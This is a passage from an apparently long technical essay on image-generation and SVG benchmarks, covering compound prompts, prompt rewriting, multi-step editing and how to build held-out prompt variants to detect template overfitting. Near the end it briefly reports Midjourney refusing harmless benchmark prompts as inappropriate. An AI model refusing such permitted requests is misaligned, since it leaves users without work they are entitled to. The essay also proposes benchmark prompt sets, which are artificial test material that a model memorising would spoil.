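Later studies of GenEval 2 mostly report Soft-TIFA, an automatic score based on a vision-language model's answers to questions about each atom. Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, also known as Nano Banana, 44.6 where people gave it 31.0, so the score isn't the percentage of prompts a person would pass. *GEMS* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports a Soft-TIFA score of 63.4 for Google's newer Nano Banana 2. That is a large improvement in under a year, and whole-prompt performance is clearly still rising.

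Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) report the highest score, 84.3, in *Look Back to Move Forward*. They trained a language model to direct an image generator, Qwen-Image-2512, and a separate editing model. After each image, the system receives feedback on which atoms are wrong. It can then start again or edit any earlier image, up to a limit of five images. The generator alone scored 29.0.

The system had a lot of help reaching that score. Its training prompts came from a set made for GenEval 2, and during the test it receives a Soft-TIFA score for every attempt and submits the highest-scoring image. Without training, a language model in the same loop scored 49.7. Training raised its position score from 64.4 to 92.5 and its counting score from 72.4 to 90.3, but its verb score only from 49.6 to 53.9. The verb result may partly reflect the scorer, which was much stricter about verbs than people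 were in the original study.

The trained system also scored 89.3 on GenEval++, whose compound prompts it hadn't trained on, while the best competing system scored 87.9. This is some evidence that the trained system learned more than GenEval 2's template, though the loop of checking and editing would help on almost any benchmark with checkable parts.

In *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained the image generator Qwen-Image-2512 on 400 GenEval 2 prompts and tested it on the other 400, where its score rose by 11.4 points. The test prompts share the training prompts' template and vocabulary, so the result shows that the gain extends to new combinations of fillers, but not whether it extends to new structures.

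### Rewriting the prompt

Rewriting prompts with a language model is standard practice in image generation, according to *Lens* (2026), a report by Microsoft's Lens team on its own image model. The image model trained on captions averaging about 109 words, so a short request differs from what it learned from. The language model turns the request into a description that resembles those captions.

Rewriting can also make binding easier. One example that Kamath and colleagues gave their rewriter, GPT-4o, expands "a photo of a green bus and a purple microwave" into separate sets of sentences about a green bus parked on the left and a purple microwave on the right. This separates the colours in the text and gives each object its own place in the picture.

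On GenEval 2, rewriting raised the share of images that human raters judged to satisfy the whole prompt from 15.3% to 29.5% for Flux.1-dev and from 26.8% to 35.8% for Qwen-Image. Gemini gained only 1.3 points, possibly because it already does something similar internally. Qwen-Image's 35.8% is close to the 38% that the independence calculation predicts from its atom score.

All three examples in GPT-4o's instructions for rewriting prompts are GenEval prompts with their expanded versions, so the instructions demonstrate how to expand that template. It is unclear whether GPT-4o would do as well on prompts with reversed roles or an unfamiliar structure.

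The benefits of prompt rewriting depend on the task and the rewriter. A study by He and colleagues found that rewriting raised the GenEval 2 scores of two open models by 8.7 and 10.8 points but made them much worse at rendering long text in images. On English text, Z-Image-Turbo's score fell from 0.912 to 0.571. The researchers attribute the decline to general-purpose rewriters that don't preserve the exact words.

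In *GenOlympiad*, Hu and colleagues tested two prompt rewriters with GPT-Image-2.5. GPT-5.6 Sol raised the image model's strict score from 14.9 to 33.0, while PromptEnhancer-32B raised it only to 15.1. Much of Sol's gain came from prompts that need a calculation, such as a request for 23 dice whose faces add up to 131. The score on these prompts rose from 6.5 to 55.8, presumably because Sol did the arithmetic and specified what to draw. The score on spatial and three-dimensional prompts fell from 18.4 to 12.5, although with roughly 90 prompts per category that drop could be due to chance.

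Prompt rewriters also add details the user didn't request. Li and colleagues used a vision-language model to find errors in generated images and correct them by rewriting the prompts. When "four brown monkeys" produced three monkeys, the new prompt restored the fourth but also put them on a mossy log at sunset. Between 59% and 74% of the model's revisions added a setting or lighting that the user hadn't mentioned.

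A model trained on rewritten prompts can learn to make such additions even when the original prompt doesn't call for them. To test this, Li and colleagues told the rewriter to put a sunset in every scene, then trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium to draw from the original prompt as it would from the rewritten one. By the fifth round of training, the share of its pictures with sunsets had risen from 2.2% to over 80%. Their own method generates two versions of the rewritten prompt, one with the correct number and one with the mistaken number, and trains only on the difference between the model's responses to them. The sunset is in both versions, so it cancels out, and the share of pictures with sunsets stayed below 4%.

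### Compound prompts in SVG

A language model that writes SVG can set each shape's colour in the code, so binding attributes to objects may be easier for it than for an image generator. The 3,200 compound prompts in *SGP-GenBench*, the SVG benchmark by Chen and colleagues, use 80 common objects, so the test depends less on whether a model can draw something unusual. A judge model rated the drawings out of 100.

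| Model | Colour | Shape | Texture | 2D position | 3D position | Total count | Count per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking | 90.5 | 85.6 | 82.4 | 80.2 | 74.4 | 94.9 | 91.4 |
| o3 | 88.9 | 73.6 | 71.7 | 81.6 | 62.0 | 91.6 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 88.1 | 65.7 | 74.9 | 77.4 | 59.1 | 94.7 | 83.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.6 | 62.7 | 48.4 | 59.3 | 43.8 | 83.5 | 60.4 |
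| GPT-4o | 62.2 | 48.7 | 34.3 | 49.7 | 37.3 | 85.9 | 51.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 7.1 | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.2 | 5.8 | 42.6 | 10.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B after training | 84.3 | 71.3 | 46.0 | 55.7 | 53.9 | 63.4 | 57.6 |

Texture and depth are difficult for reasons other than the sentence structure of the prompt. Every model in the table did better on colour than on texture. Chen and colleagues point out that a colour is a single setting in the code, whereas a metallic apple needs extra shapes for its highlights and reflections. Depth is harder than two-dimensional position because later shapes cover earlier ones, so the model has to write the objects in the right order.

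The two counting columns are more informative about binding. The prompts ask for 3 to 10 objects, and GPT-4o scored 85.9 for the total but only 51.1 for the number of each item. It often drew the right total but the wrong mix, such as seven pieces of fruit that weren't the requested three apples and four bananas. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, the gap was only 3.5 points. The gap doesn't measure only binding, because unrecognisable objects make it hard for the judge to count each kind.

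The same problem affects Qwen-2.5-7B's improvement after training. Its colour score rose by 77 points, but its score for drawing recognisable items also rose, from 5.8 to 47.5. Before training, it failed compound prompts largely because it could barely draw the objects. The rise in its colour score is therefore stronger evidence of better drawing than of better sentence understanding.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do much better. The benchmark doesn't report how often a drawing satisfies its whole prompt, so the independence calculation can't be repeated for SVG. *GenOlympiad* makes a more recent comparison, but its language models drew with HTML and JavaScript. On prompts about large quantities and exact measurements, GPT-6 Astra scored 40.8 under strict scoring, and the best image generator, Nano Banana Pro, scored 17.1. A program can draw exactly 35 objects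 by repeating an instruction 35 times, which an image generator has no direct way to do.

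## Multi-step prompts

Multi-step prompts make different demands on a model depending on whether they describe ordered events, request a series of edits or require it to infer what to draw.

A prompt about a sequence of events might read: "A pelican rides a bicycle to a pond, leans it against a tree and swims out. Draw the scene at the end." The picture should show a pelican on the water and a bicycle against a tree. The model has to track where everything ends up and leave out the riding, even though the prompt mentions it. A model trained on many examples of pelicans riding bicycles may well draw the pelican on the bicycle anyway.

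A user might give the model a picture of a pelican on a bicycle and ask it to "put a basket on the handlebars", then to "paint it yellow". The model has to apply the second instruction to the basket and leave the rest of the picture unchanged. *Pico-Banana-400K* (2025), a training set for image editing, includes similar sequences, such as "add a hat to the cat" followed by "change the color of it".

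Other prompts require a deduction before drawing: "A pelican is cycling straight towards the setting sun. Draw the pelican and its shadow." The shadow has to stretch behind the bicycle, a detail that isn't in the prompt.

The benchmarks below cover edits and deductions, but not stories with an end state. Only a test that presents the same content both in one step and in several can provide evidence of template overfitting. Without that comparison, a low score on ten edits could mean that the edits were hard.

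### How errors add up

If a model gets each step right 90% of the time and the steps are independent, it gets all five steps right 0.9^5 ≈ 59% of the time. The same calculation applies to the atoms of a compound prompt, but steps happen in order, so the model has a chance to detect and repair an error. In the table, the model gets one retry after each error it detects, each retry is as reliable as the first attempt, and the check never rejects correct work.

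| Type of check | Chance that all five steps are right |
|---|---|
| None | 59% |
| Catches every error after each step | 95% |
| Catches half of the errors after each step | 75% |
| Catches any error, but only at the end, and the model starts again once | 83% |

An early error can also spoil later steps. If the basket never appears, the model can't paint it yellow. This doesn't change the 59%, because the series has already failed, but it lowers the success rate of the later steps. Suppose each step succeeds only half the time after an error. The fifth step would then succeed 76% of the time, and multiplying the success rates of all five steps would give 38%, below the true 59%. Testers can avoid this underestimate by measuring each step only in series where every earlier step was correct.

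Damage too small to count as an error is more serious, because it can make the next step less reliable even when every earlier step succeeded. Image editors often have this problem.

### Long series of edits

*On-Policy Self-Distillation for Multi-Turn Image Editing* (Zhao, Zhuo and Elhoseiny, 2026) introduced LME-Bench, a set of 100 editing sessions with ten edits each. Six edits in each session change a particular object or attribute, and four change the whole picture, for example its style. For each edit, the model receives only the new instruction and its own previous picture. GPT-4o judges the results. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which every edit so far succeeded.

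| Model | 3 edits | 5 edits | 8 edits | 10 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-2 | 100 | 98 | 98 | 96 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 100 | 100 | 97 | 91 |
| Nano Banana | 67 | 66 | 63 | 56 |
| GPT-Image-1 | 82 | 48 | 9 | 1 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 | 98 | 43 | 8 | 3 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit-2511 after extra training | 100 | 91 | 63 | 44 |

The newest models in the table handle ten edits well, which means long sessions are no longer a general weakness of image editors. OpenAI's models went from 1% to 96% in one generation.

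Independent errors can't explain the scores of the original Qwen model. It completed three edits in 98% of sessions, a success rate of more than 99% per edit. At that rate, about 93% of its sessions would have succeeded through all ten edits, but only 3% did. Between the third and fifth edits, its success rate fell to about 66% per edit. The instructions probably weren't getting much harder, since the last ones in each session are all local edits. Nano Banana, by contrast, failed a third of its sessions within three edits, then had a success rate of about 97% per edit. Zhao and colleagues attribute its early failures mainly to edits that change the whole picture.

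One proposed explanation for the collapse of models like Qwen is that they learn to edit clean pictures, but in a long session they have to edit their own output, which contains small flaws. Even when the instruction is to leave everything unchanged, the picture changes slightly each time.

To fix this, Zhao and colleagues had the model copy a picture repeatedly so that flaws built up. They then trained it to edit the flawed copy as an earlier version of the model would edit the clean original. The training used about 2,000 pictures, each with a single instruction. The share of fully successful ten-edit sessions rose from 3% to 44%, while the model's single-edit score on another benchmark, ImgEdit, hardly changed (4.51 to 4.49). The model could already make the edits and mainly lacked training on its own flawed pictures.

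The Qwen model beat Nano Banana on ImgEdit, 4.51 to 4.29, but completed only 24% of the five-edit sessions on MSE-Bench, compared with Nano Banana's 63%. The training experiment suggests that unfamiliar input pictures caused the low completion rate. Template overfitting to a single-edit benchmark could produce the same pattern, and the experiment doesn't rule out that some tuning also contributed.

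Benchmarks with only a few consecutive edits can miss this kind of collapse. According to *ACEdit* (2026), EdiVal uses three edits in a row, MagicBrush at most three and MSE-Bench five. On LME-Bench, the Qwen model still looked nearly perfect after three edits.

Even long benchmarks can rank the same models differently. *MTEdit* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 100 series of eight edits and scored each edit from 0 to 10 for how well it followed the instruction. After a failure, all later edits in that series score zero. On the eighth edit, Nano Banana Pro averaged 8.83 and GPT-Image-2 averaged 7.11. GPT-Image-2 ranked higher on LME-Bench, but by only five sessions.

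The results differ more for Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, which averaged 6.87 on the eighth edit on one benchmark. Because failed series score zero, at least 69% of its series must have survived the first seven edits. On LME-Bench, only 8% of its sessions survived eight. The two benchmarks use different pictures, edits, judges and pass marks, so eight edits in a row are not equally difficult on both.

*MTEdit* also reports that fine-tuning a related model, Qwen-Image-Edit-Causal, on 500,000 series of edits raised its score on the first edit from 8.89 to 9.74 and on the eighth from 3.17 to 7.45. The test uses the same format as the training data, so it doesn't show whether the model would also do better on a story with an end state.

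### The same edits in one prompt

In *EdiVal-Agent*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared single-step and multi-step prompts more directly. They wrote three edits for each of 572 real photographs, such as changing an object's colour or moving a cup. Models either made the edits one at a time or received all three instructions in a single prompt. The table shows the percentage of photographs for which all three edits succeeded.

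| Model | One at a time | All in one prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 38.4 | 28.8 |
| Nano Banana | 35.4 | 28.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 28.4 | 21.9 |
| Qwen-Image-Edit | 22.6 | 27.6 |
| Step1X-Edit | 17.8 | 15.7 |
| FLUX.1-Kontext-dev | 16.6 | 19.6 |

Splitting the work into steps helped the top three models but hurt Qwen-Image-Edit. Qwen succeeded on 73% of first edits, about as often as GPT-Image-1. Among series with no earlier errors, its success rate fell to 60% on the second edit and 51% on the third. With a single prompt, it doesn't have to edit its own pictures. A tester who used only one format could therefore misjudge how well a model handles several instructions.

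For stronger models, errors accumulate about as they would if each edit succeeded or failed independently. Seedream 4.0, the best model on this measure, made each edit correctly about 76% of the time. Multiplying its three success rates gives 43.7%, close to its measured score of 41.6%.

The researchers also varied the combined prompt for Qwen-Image-Edit. The model scored 27.6% with the original prompt, 26.9% when the instructions were joined with "first", "then" and "last", and 27.1% when they were shuffled. These differences are too small to mean much, and they don't show whether the model understands order, because most of the edits lead to the same picture in any order.

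Testing whether a model follows steps in order requires instructions whose result depends on that order. "Add a second pelican. Give every pelican a hat" should produce two hats, but if the sentences are reversed, only the first pelican should get one. As with reversed roles, a model that ignored order would tend to fail one of the two prompts.

Some comparisons between single and multiple edits are less well matched. In *Omni IIE Bench* (2026), the multi-turn instructions are generally shorter and easier than the single-turn ones, so models often score higher for following them. The same models still preserve the background less well over several turns, but the difference in instructions makes the scores a poor measure of how extra steps affect performance.

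### Prompts that need working out first

A model can fail a prompt that requires a deduction because it doesn't infer what to draw, or because it can't draw it. One way to tell these causes apart is to have a language model do the reasoning and describe the result explicitly.

*T2I-ReasonBench* (Sun, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested image models on 800 prompts about idioms, designs that contain text, unnamed people or things, and science. For example, a picture of "a trampoline with an iron ball on it" should show the surface sagging deeply. The models received each prompt first in its original wording and then in a version GPT-4o had rewritten to describe the intended picture. An automatic judge scored each picture against questions written for its prompt.

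| Model | Original prompt | Rewritten prompt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 78.7 | 81.1 |
| Gemini 2.0 | 64.8 | 73.9 |
| HiDream-I1 | 57.0 | 71.5 |
| SD 3.5 Large | 49.3 | 71.6 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 47.0 | 69.3 |
| Janus-Pro-7B | 36.5 | 62.1 |

SD 3.5 Large trailed GPT-Image-1 by 29.4 points with the original prompts, but by only 9.5 with the rewritten ones, in which GPT-4o had already done the reasoning. The rewriting raised SD 3.5 Large's score by 32.1 points on idioms but by only 10.2 on designs with text, where the model still had to draw the letters correctly.

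In *R2I-Bench*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found a similar split on 3,068 prompts. Models often drew the things a prompt named without working out what it implied. Asked for "either a spoon or a bowl", most drew both. Having GPT-4o rewrite the prompts raised SD3-medium's overall score from 0.45 to 0.58, still well short of gpt-image-1's 0.77. The score rose from 0.18 to 0.76 on prompts about cause and effect, but only from 0.19 to 0.22 on mathematical prompts. This suggests that either SD3-medium couldn't draw the answer even with GPT-4o's help, or GPT-4o described it badly.

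These comparisons keep the intended content the same, but rewriting also adds detail, which can help even when a prompt needs no reasoning. R2I-Bench already has a reference caption for every prompt, and T2I-ReasonBench has a plain statement of the meaning for its prompts about science and unnamed people or things. Giving models these captions and statements directly would be a cleaner test of how well they draw the content once it is spelled out, without relying on GPT-4o's rewriting.

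Neither benchmark tracks a model as it trains on a template, but R2I-Bench includes three versions of the image generator Show-o with added reasoning methods. They scored 0.34 to 0.38 overall, compared with 0.36 for the original. On compositional prompts they scored 0.45 to 0.49, down from the original's 0.59. Comparing these changes with the same versions' GenEval scores would show whether improvements on simple templates failed to carry over.

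All these image models date from 2025 or earlier, but the gains from GPT-5.6 Sol's rewriting in GenOlympiad suggest that separating reasoning from drawing still helps newer models on very hard prompts.

### Editing and revising SVG

If a language model changes only the colour of a basket in an SVG file, the pelican stays exactly as it was. A tester can compare the old and new files to see which shapes changed. A model that rewrites the whole file could still introduce errors elsewhere.

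In *Code-driven AI illustrations are more useful than images from dedicated image models*, Willison (2026) describes reliable editing over several rounds as a major advantage of drawing with code, though he notes that recent image models can also manage it. He had Gemini 4 Neon design an SVG poster in Google's AI Studio, which doesn't render SVG files. The model couldn't detect that some text overflowed its box, so Willison had to send it screenshots. Language models can make visual mistakes that are hard to spot in code, and they need an image of the drawing to fix them.

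*SVGenius* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2025) tests both editing and generation, but not on comparable scales. It sorts 300 icons into three levels of difficulty by the complexity of their code. In the table, the editing score is the percentage of style edits, such as moving or recolouring an element, that the model got right. The generation score measures how well a new drawing matches its description.

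| Model | Editing: easy | Editing: medium | Editing: hard | Generation: easy | Generation: medium | Generation: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 79.8 | 59.7 | 52.6 | 92.9 | 87.6 | 88.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.6 | 62.2 | 51.6 | 91.4 | 83.0 | 83.1 |
| GPT-4o | 78.5 | 50.6 | 42.7 | 91.0 | 84.7 | 82.8 |

Editing scores fell by 27 to 36 points from easy to hard icons, while generation scores fell by only 5 to 8. The larger drop doesn't show that editing is harder, because an edit is either right or wrong, while a poor drawing can still resemble its description. Each edit was also a single request, so the results don't show how errors build up over a series of edits. The models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones probably do much better.

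Robert Glaser (2025), in *Agentic Pelican on a Bicycle*, tested whether models could repair their own drawings. He gave models Willison's original prompt and told them to render their drawing, look at it, improve the code and repeat until they were satisfied. The models, which included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, stopped after three to six versions.

Most models kept their first composition and refined the details, while Gemini changed the pelican's pose and the bicycle's position. Claude Opus 4.1 added a bicycle chain and gave the pelican arms that held the handlebars. GPT-5.1 at its low reasoning setting made the sun glow but left the bicycle broken. GPT-5-Codex started with a confusing stack of pelican parts and added more.

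Glaser judged the drawings by eye and showed one run per model and setting, so the test doesn't measure how often revision helps. It does show that a model can't repair a drawing just by looking at it, because it also has to recognise what is wrong. Feedback that names the errors, as in Wang and colleagues' GenEval 2 experiment, may work better.

Glaser's procedure has several steps, but the picture he asked for is still a pelican riding a bicycle. Running the same loop on "a bicycle riding a pelican" would reveal more about template overfitting. If a model first drew the pelican riding the bicycle, the later versions would show whether it corrected the roles or only added details such as spokes.

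### Arithmetic word problems

Researchers studied the effect of added steps in text before they had good tests for pictures. *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh et al., 2024) turned school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K benchmark into templates with changeable names and numbers, then made harder versions by adding one or two clauses that each required more calculation. With two extra clauses, the accuracy of Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, fell from about 79% to about 42%, while OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, stayed above 90%.

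Some of that drop may reflect the added difficulty. Chained questions provide a better comparison because each part has its own score. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. For example, the first might ask how many fish a pelican catches in three days at four a day, and the second how many remain after it eats five.

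The product of a model's accuracies on the two sets of separate questions gives the share of pairs it should solve. Most of the models that Hosseini and colleagues tested solved fewer, and the gap was larger for smaller models and those specialised in mathematics.

They also found that as an open model trained longer on GSM8K, its accuracy kept rising on ordinary GSM8K problems but fell on the chained pairs. Because the pairs consist of the same kind of problem, this is much stronger evidence of template overfitting than a low score on long problems. A similar experiment could train an image editor on single edits and track its success on the same edits given in a series and in one combined prompt. If success failed to improve only on the series, the likely cause would be the model's difficulty editing its own output. If it also failed to improve on the combined prompt, template overfitting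 would be more likely.

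## Building held-out variants

Few published benchmarks put the same concepts into several sentence structures, so anyone who wants to test for template overfitting will probably have to write the prompts. The procedure has six steps:

1. Write the template with typed slots. In "a [animal] riding a [vehicle]", the types limit the rider to animals and the thing it rides to vehicles.
2. Define the operations that change a prompt, such as negating the action, joining two scenes, reversing the roles, adding a step or paraphrasing.
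3. Apply every operation to the same fillers, so that the pelican and the bicycle appear in every structure.
4. Remove prompts that no picture could satisfy and prompts that almost any picture would satisfy.
5. Give each variant a partner that differs only in the feature under test.
6. Keep whole structures out of training and tuning. To test negation, a developer has to leave out every negated prompt, not just the ones in the test.

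Slot types matter because random fillers soon produce nonsense. Kamath and colleagues' generator for GenEval 2 allows verbs such as "chasing" only between two animate objects, which rules out prompts like "a bagel chasing a flamingo". *ConceptMix* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark that combines randomly chosen concepts, leaves out actions because most objects can't cut, dance or fly. This makes random sampling more efficient, but the benchmark can't test actions such as riding.

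An edit meant to produce an opposite prompt should change which pictures are correct. *HumanBench*, a benchmark for pictures of people by Jain, Vatsa and Singh, uses a table of fixed swaps to turn each prompt into one that its picture shouldn't match. "Above" becomes "below", "two" becomes "seven" and "laughing" becomes "crying". But "standing" becomes "eating", and people can eat standing up, so one picture could match both prompts.

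### The pelican grid in five structures

The eight animals and six vehicles in *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* make 48 filler pairs. Each pair goes into five structures, the original and four variants, for a total of 240 prompts. The table shows the prompts for the pelican and the bicycle. For a language model, every prompt follows the words "Generate an SVG of".

| Structure | Prompt | Partner |
|---|---|---|
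| Original | a pelican riding a bicycle | none |
| Negated | a pelican and a bicycle, where the pelican is not riding the bicycle | the same prompt without "not" |
| Joined | a pelican riding a bicycle and an otter riding a skateboard | each half on its own |
| Reversed | a bicycle riding a pelican | the original |
| Extra step | a pelican riding a bicycle. Make the pelican green and the bicycle purple, then swap the two colours | a purple pelican riding a green bicycle |

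The grid already contains the partners for the joined and reversed prompts. The other two variants need 48 extra prompts each, which brings the total to 336. The positive partner of the negated prompt also serves as a paraphrase of the original.

The tester can choose the second half of each joined prompt by moving three places along Castillo's list of animals and two places along the list of vehicles, returning to the start when a list runs out. Each filler pair then appears once as a first half and once as a second half, and no prompt repeats an animal or a vehicle.

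The extra-step prompt uses unusual colours, green and purple, because models tend to draw red bicycles. If the final bicycle had to be red, a model could get half the answer right by default. With green and purple, a model that skips the swap gives both objects the wrong colour.

The reversed prompt breaks the slot types, since bicycles don't ride anything. It can still be drawn if the tester decides beforehand what counts as correct, such as a bicycle on the pelican's back. A model might treat the wording as a mistake and draw the usual scene, which would be a reasonable interpretation of what the user wanted. Also testing "a bicycle on top of a pelican" would help distinguish that interpretation from a failure to track which object rides which.

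If seven models each drew all 240 prompts three times, they would produce 5,040 images, at a total cost of about $400 based on Castillo's figure of about 8 cents per image. The extra partners would raise the total to 7,056 images and about $560.

The cost depends heavily on the models and their reasoning settings. In comparisons Willison published in November 2026, one pelican drawing cost 2.25 cents with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at its low setting and 88.71 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra at its maximum. At those prices, the 720 drawings each model makes for the 240-prompt set would cost about $16 with Gemini and $639 with GPT. Prompts with more to draw would probably cost more.

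Each model would produce 144 drawings per structure. If about half of them were correct, the margin of error would be about 8 percentage points, or somewhat more if drawings of the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together. That sample is large enough to find a model that does badly on one structure, but not to compare individual filler pairs, which get only three drawings each.

### Prompts to leave out

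Given the prompt "a whale and a boat", most models would probably draw the whale in the water beside the boat, so adding that the whale is not riding the boat would test very little. To filter out such pairs, a tester can generate a few pictures from the two nouns alone and drop any pair whose pictures rarely show the animal riding. The pelican and bicycle pair may well pass this check, because a model could put the pelican on the bicycle without being asked.

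Screening prompts for plausibility doesn't replace this check. *NegT2IBench* used a language model to screen combinations for plausibility, but the released prompts still include "a photo of a non-brown orange" and a request for a non-plastic sandwich. Almost any orange or sandwich would pass, unless the word "brown" or "plastic" itself influenced the picture.

Strangeness alone is no reason to reject a prompt. Wu and colleagues had GPT-4o reject contradictory prompts, such as one for a triangle-shaped person, but keep one for a horse with the texture of glass. Models are unlikely to have seen many glass horses, which makes the prompt a better test. Ambiguity is a better reason to change a prompt. For example, Castillo's prompt said "plane" when it should have said "airplane".

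Some services also refuse harmless prompts. Midjourney rejected 20 prompts from Jain and colleagues as inappropriate, including "A woman below a leather table". If a service refuses one prompt in a matched pair, the tester should drop the pair for every model so that all models are tested on the same prompts.

### Holding out structures instead of random prompts

Suppose 48 of the 240 prompts are negated, and a developer sets aside 48 prompts at random and trains on the other 192. About 38 negated prompts would remain in the training set, so a good score on the ten or so in the test set would show only that the model could handle new fillers in a structure it had practised. Setting aside all 48 negated prompts would test whether it could handle negation without that practice.

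Holding out objects still leaves new templates untested. Wan and colleagues trained the image model FUDOKI on GenEval-style prompts with 60 kinds of object and tested it on 20 others. Its overall score rose from 0.56 to 0.77, and its position score from 0.32 to 0.71. These gains show that some of what the model learned applied to new objects, but every test prompt used a template from training.

Splits by structure come from earlier research on whether neural networks can recombine what they have learned. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2018) introduced SCAN, a task in which a network translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. Networks got more than 99% of commands right when the test commands were a random sample, but about 1% at best when training included "jump" only on its own and the test combined it with other words.

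Kim and Linzen (2020) used sentences closer to ordinary English in *COGS*. In one test, a noun seen only as a subject in training appeared as an object, which resembles a role reversal. Accuracy was 96% to 99% on ordinary test sentences but only 16% to 35% on the new combinations and structures. The networks in both studies were small and trained from scratch, so the scores don't apply to current language models, but they show that testing on a random split can miss large failures to generalize.

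Contrast sets change the test data but not the training data. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) had experts make small edits to existing test examples, usually enough to change the correct answer. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited examples. Matched pairs of prompts use the same idea.

Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, applied this kind of control to image generation. They trained small image models from scratch on pictures of simple shapes, so they knew exactly what the training data contained. They trained one model on circles with whole-number radii from 5 to 20 pixels. It drew 96.8% of circles correctly when the radius fell between two training values, such as 12.5 pixels, but only 51.5% when the radius was outside the range. A random sample of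 held-out prompts is like the in-between radii, because it only fills gaps in the range covered by training.

Increasing the training set from 10,000 to 80,000 images made no clear difference to how well the models handled sizes, positions, rotations or counts outside the training range. When the models had to combine skills, such as colour and shape, training on more distinct combinations helped more than training on more examples of each combination.

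Results can also vary a lot between training runs. Sethi and colleagues trained ten models to rotate an arrow, changing only the random seed. On angles outside the training range, four had average errors below 2 degrees and three had errors above 30. A developer who trained only one model could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about whether a skill transfers. These models receive numbers and labels instead of sentences, so the experiments can't show how a model would deal with "not" or reversed roles.

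Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, so they can't confirm that a structure was held out. *Local Mechanisms of Compositional Generalization in Conditional Diffusion* (2025) raises this problem for SDXL, a widely used image model. The researchers turned to a model with searchable training captions and searched them for keywords from their test prompts. This model produced at least some plausible images for prompts outside its training data, which the researchers call preliminary evidence.

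A keyword search works for unusual combinations of objects but not for reversed roles, because "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog" have the same keywords. The search would also have to check which animal is chasing the other.

### Rules or a language model

A tester can write the variants with fixed rules or ask a language model to write them. Rules make it easy to produce matched pairs. *NegT2IBench* uses rules to generate every sentence, so a positive prompt and its negated partner differ only by a "non-" or a "not". The results can be clumsy, as in "a photo of a skis and a skateboard".

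Generating prompts by rule also creates a new template that models can overfit. Every negated relation in *NegT2IBench* is in a clause that begins with "where", such as "where the backpack is not above the parking meter". A developer could train on thousands of these sentences and raise the benchmark score without making the model better at drawing "a desk without a lamp".

*TIIF-Bench* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how repetitive templates can be. In T2I-CompBench++, all 2,000 prompts about two- and three-dimensional position are five to eight words long. When the researchers treated prompts with very similar CLIP encodings as duplicates, fewer than 30% of the prompts in the whole benchmark were distinct.

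That method would be a poor way to remove duplicates from a set of structural variants. Wei and colleagues point out that CLIP confuses a boy below a bee with a bee below a boy. A filter based on CLIP could therefore delete one member of a role-reversed pair as a duplicate. Comparing the fillers and the structure directly would avoid this.

Rewriting prompts with a language model produces more varied sentences but can change the prompts' meaning. *TIIF-Bench* has a short and a long version of every prompt, with the same core meaning, and GPT-4o wrote the long ones. One short prompt asks for more birds than fish. In the long version, the birds "vastly outnumber" the fish at dawn. Six birds and five fish would satisfy the short prompt but not the long one, so a lower score on the long version wouldn't necessarily mean that the model being tested was sensitive to length.

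### Writing 760,000 pairs with a language model

*T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts* describes how its researchers built T2I-NSI, a much larger set of model-written prompts. They started with a catalogue of 5,082 objects. For each object, they requested ten prompt pairs in every combination of three forms of negation and five levels of complexity:

5,082 × 3 × 5 × 10 = 762,300 pairs

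The forms were opposites, prefixes or suffixes (as in "unlit"), and separate negation words.

The researchers first asked seven language models to write 7,500 pairs each. Leading closed models wrote the best prompts but were too slow and expensive for the full set. Small open models often broke the specification, for example by using "not" where the request called for a prefix. All seven models did worst on prefixes and suffixes. The researchers chose DeepSeek v3.2, an open model they could run themselves.

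An automatic format check left 759,869 valid pairs. Of the 2,431 missing pairs, 1,056 should have used a prefix or suffix, 851 a separate negation word and 524 an opposite. Losing 0.3% of the pairs hardly matters, but a correctly formatted pair in the wrong category can do more damage. For example, filing "a lamp that is not lit" under prefixes blurs the comparison between "unlit" and "not lit". A simple rule that looks for the word "not" would catch this error.

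The researchers also checked a sample of 300 pairs by hand and found five that needed minor corrections. If the sample is representative, about 13,000 pairs in the full set have similar faults, although the true number could be less than half or more than twice that.

Even correct pairs can differ in more than the negation. One positive prompt is "A tiger is present in a dense jungle clearing", and its partner is "The tiger is absent from the dense jungle clearing." The change from "a" to "the" probably has little effect, but generating the partner by rule would have avoided it.

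Using different prompt writers for different image generators also makes it harder to compare the generators fairly. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the prompts for the closed generators and DeepSeek wrote those for the open ones, so a fair comparison required another 7,200 images.

Combining the two methods would work well for the pelican set. Rules could set the fillers, the structure and the conditions for a correct picture, and a language model could then write several versions of each prompt. A separate check would reject any version that added a requirement, left out an object or used the wrong form of negation.

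### Failures caused by wording

A model that can handle a variant's structure can still fail it because the sentence is awkward. In *ConceptMix++*, Gan, Tinaz and colleagues (2025) tested how much wording matters by having GPT-4o repeatedly rewrite prompts from *ConceptMix*, judging the picture from each version and using that feedback to write the next. The table gives average scores out of 100. Each prompt describes an object and a number of added concepts, and the scoring requires all of them to be right.

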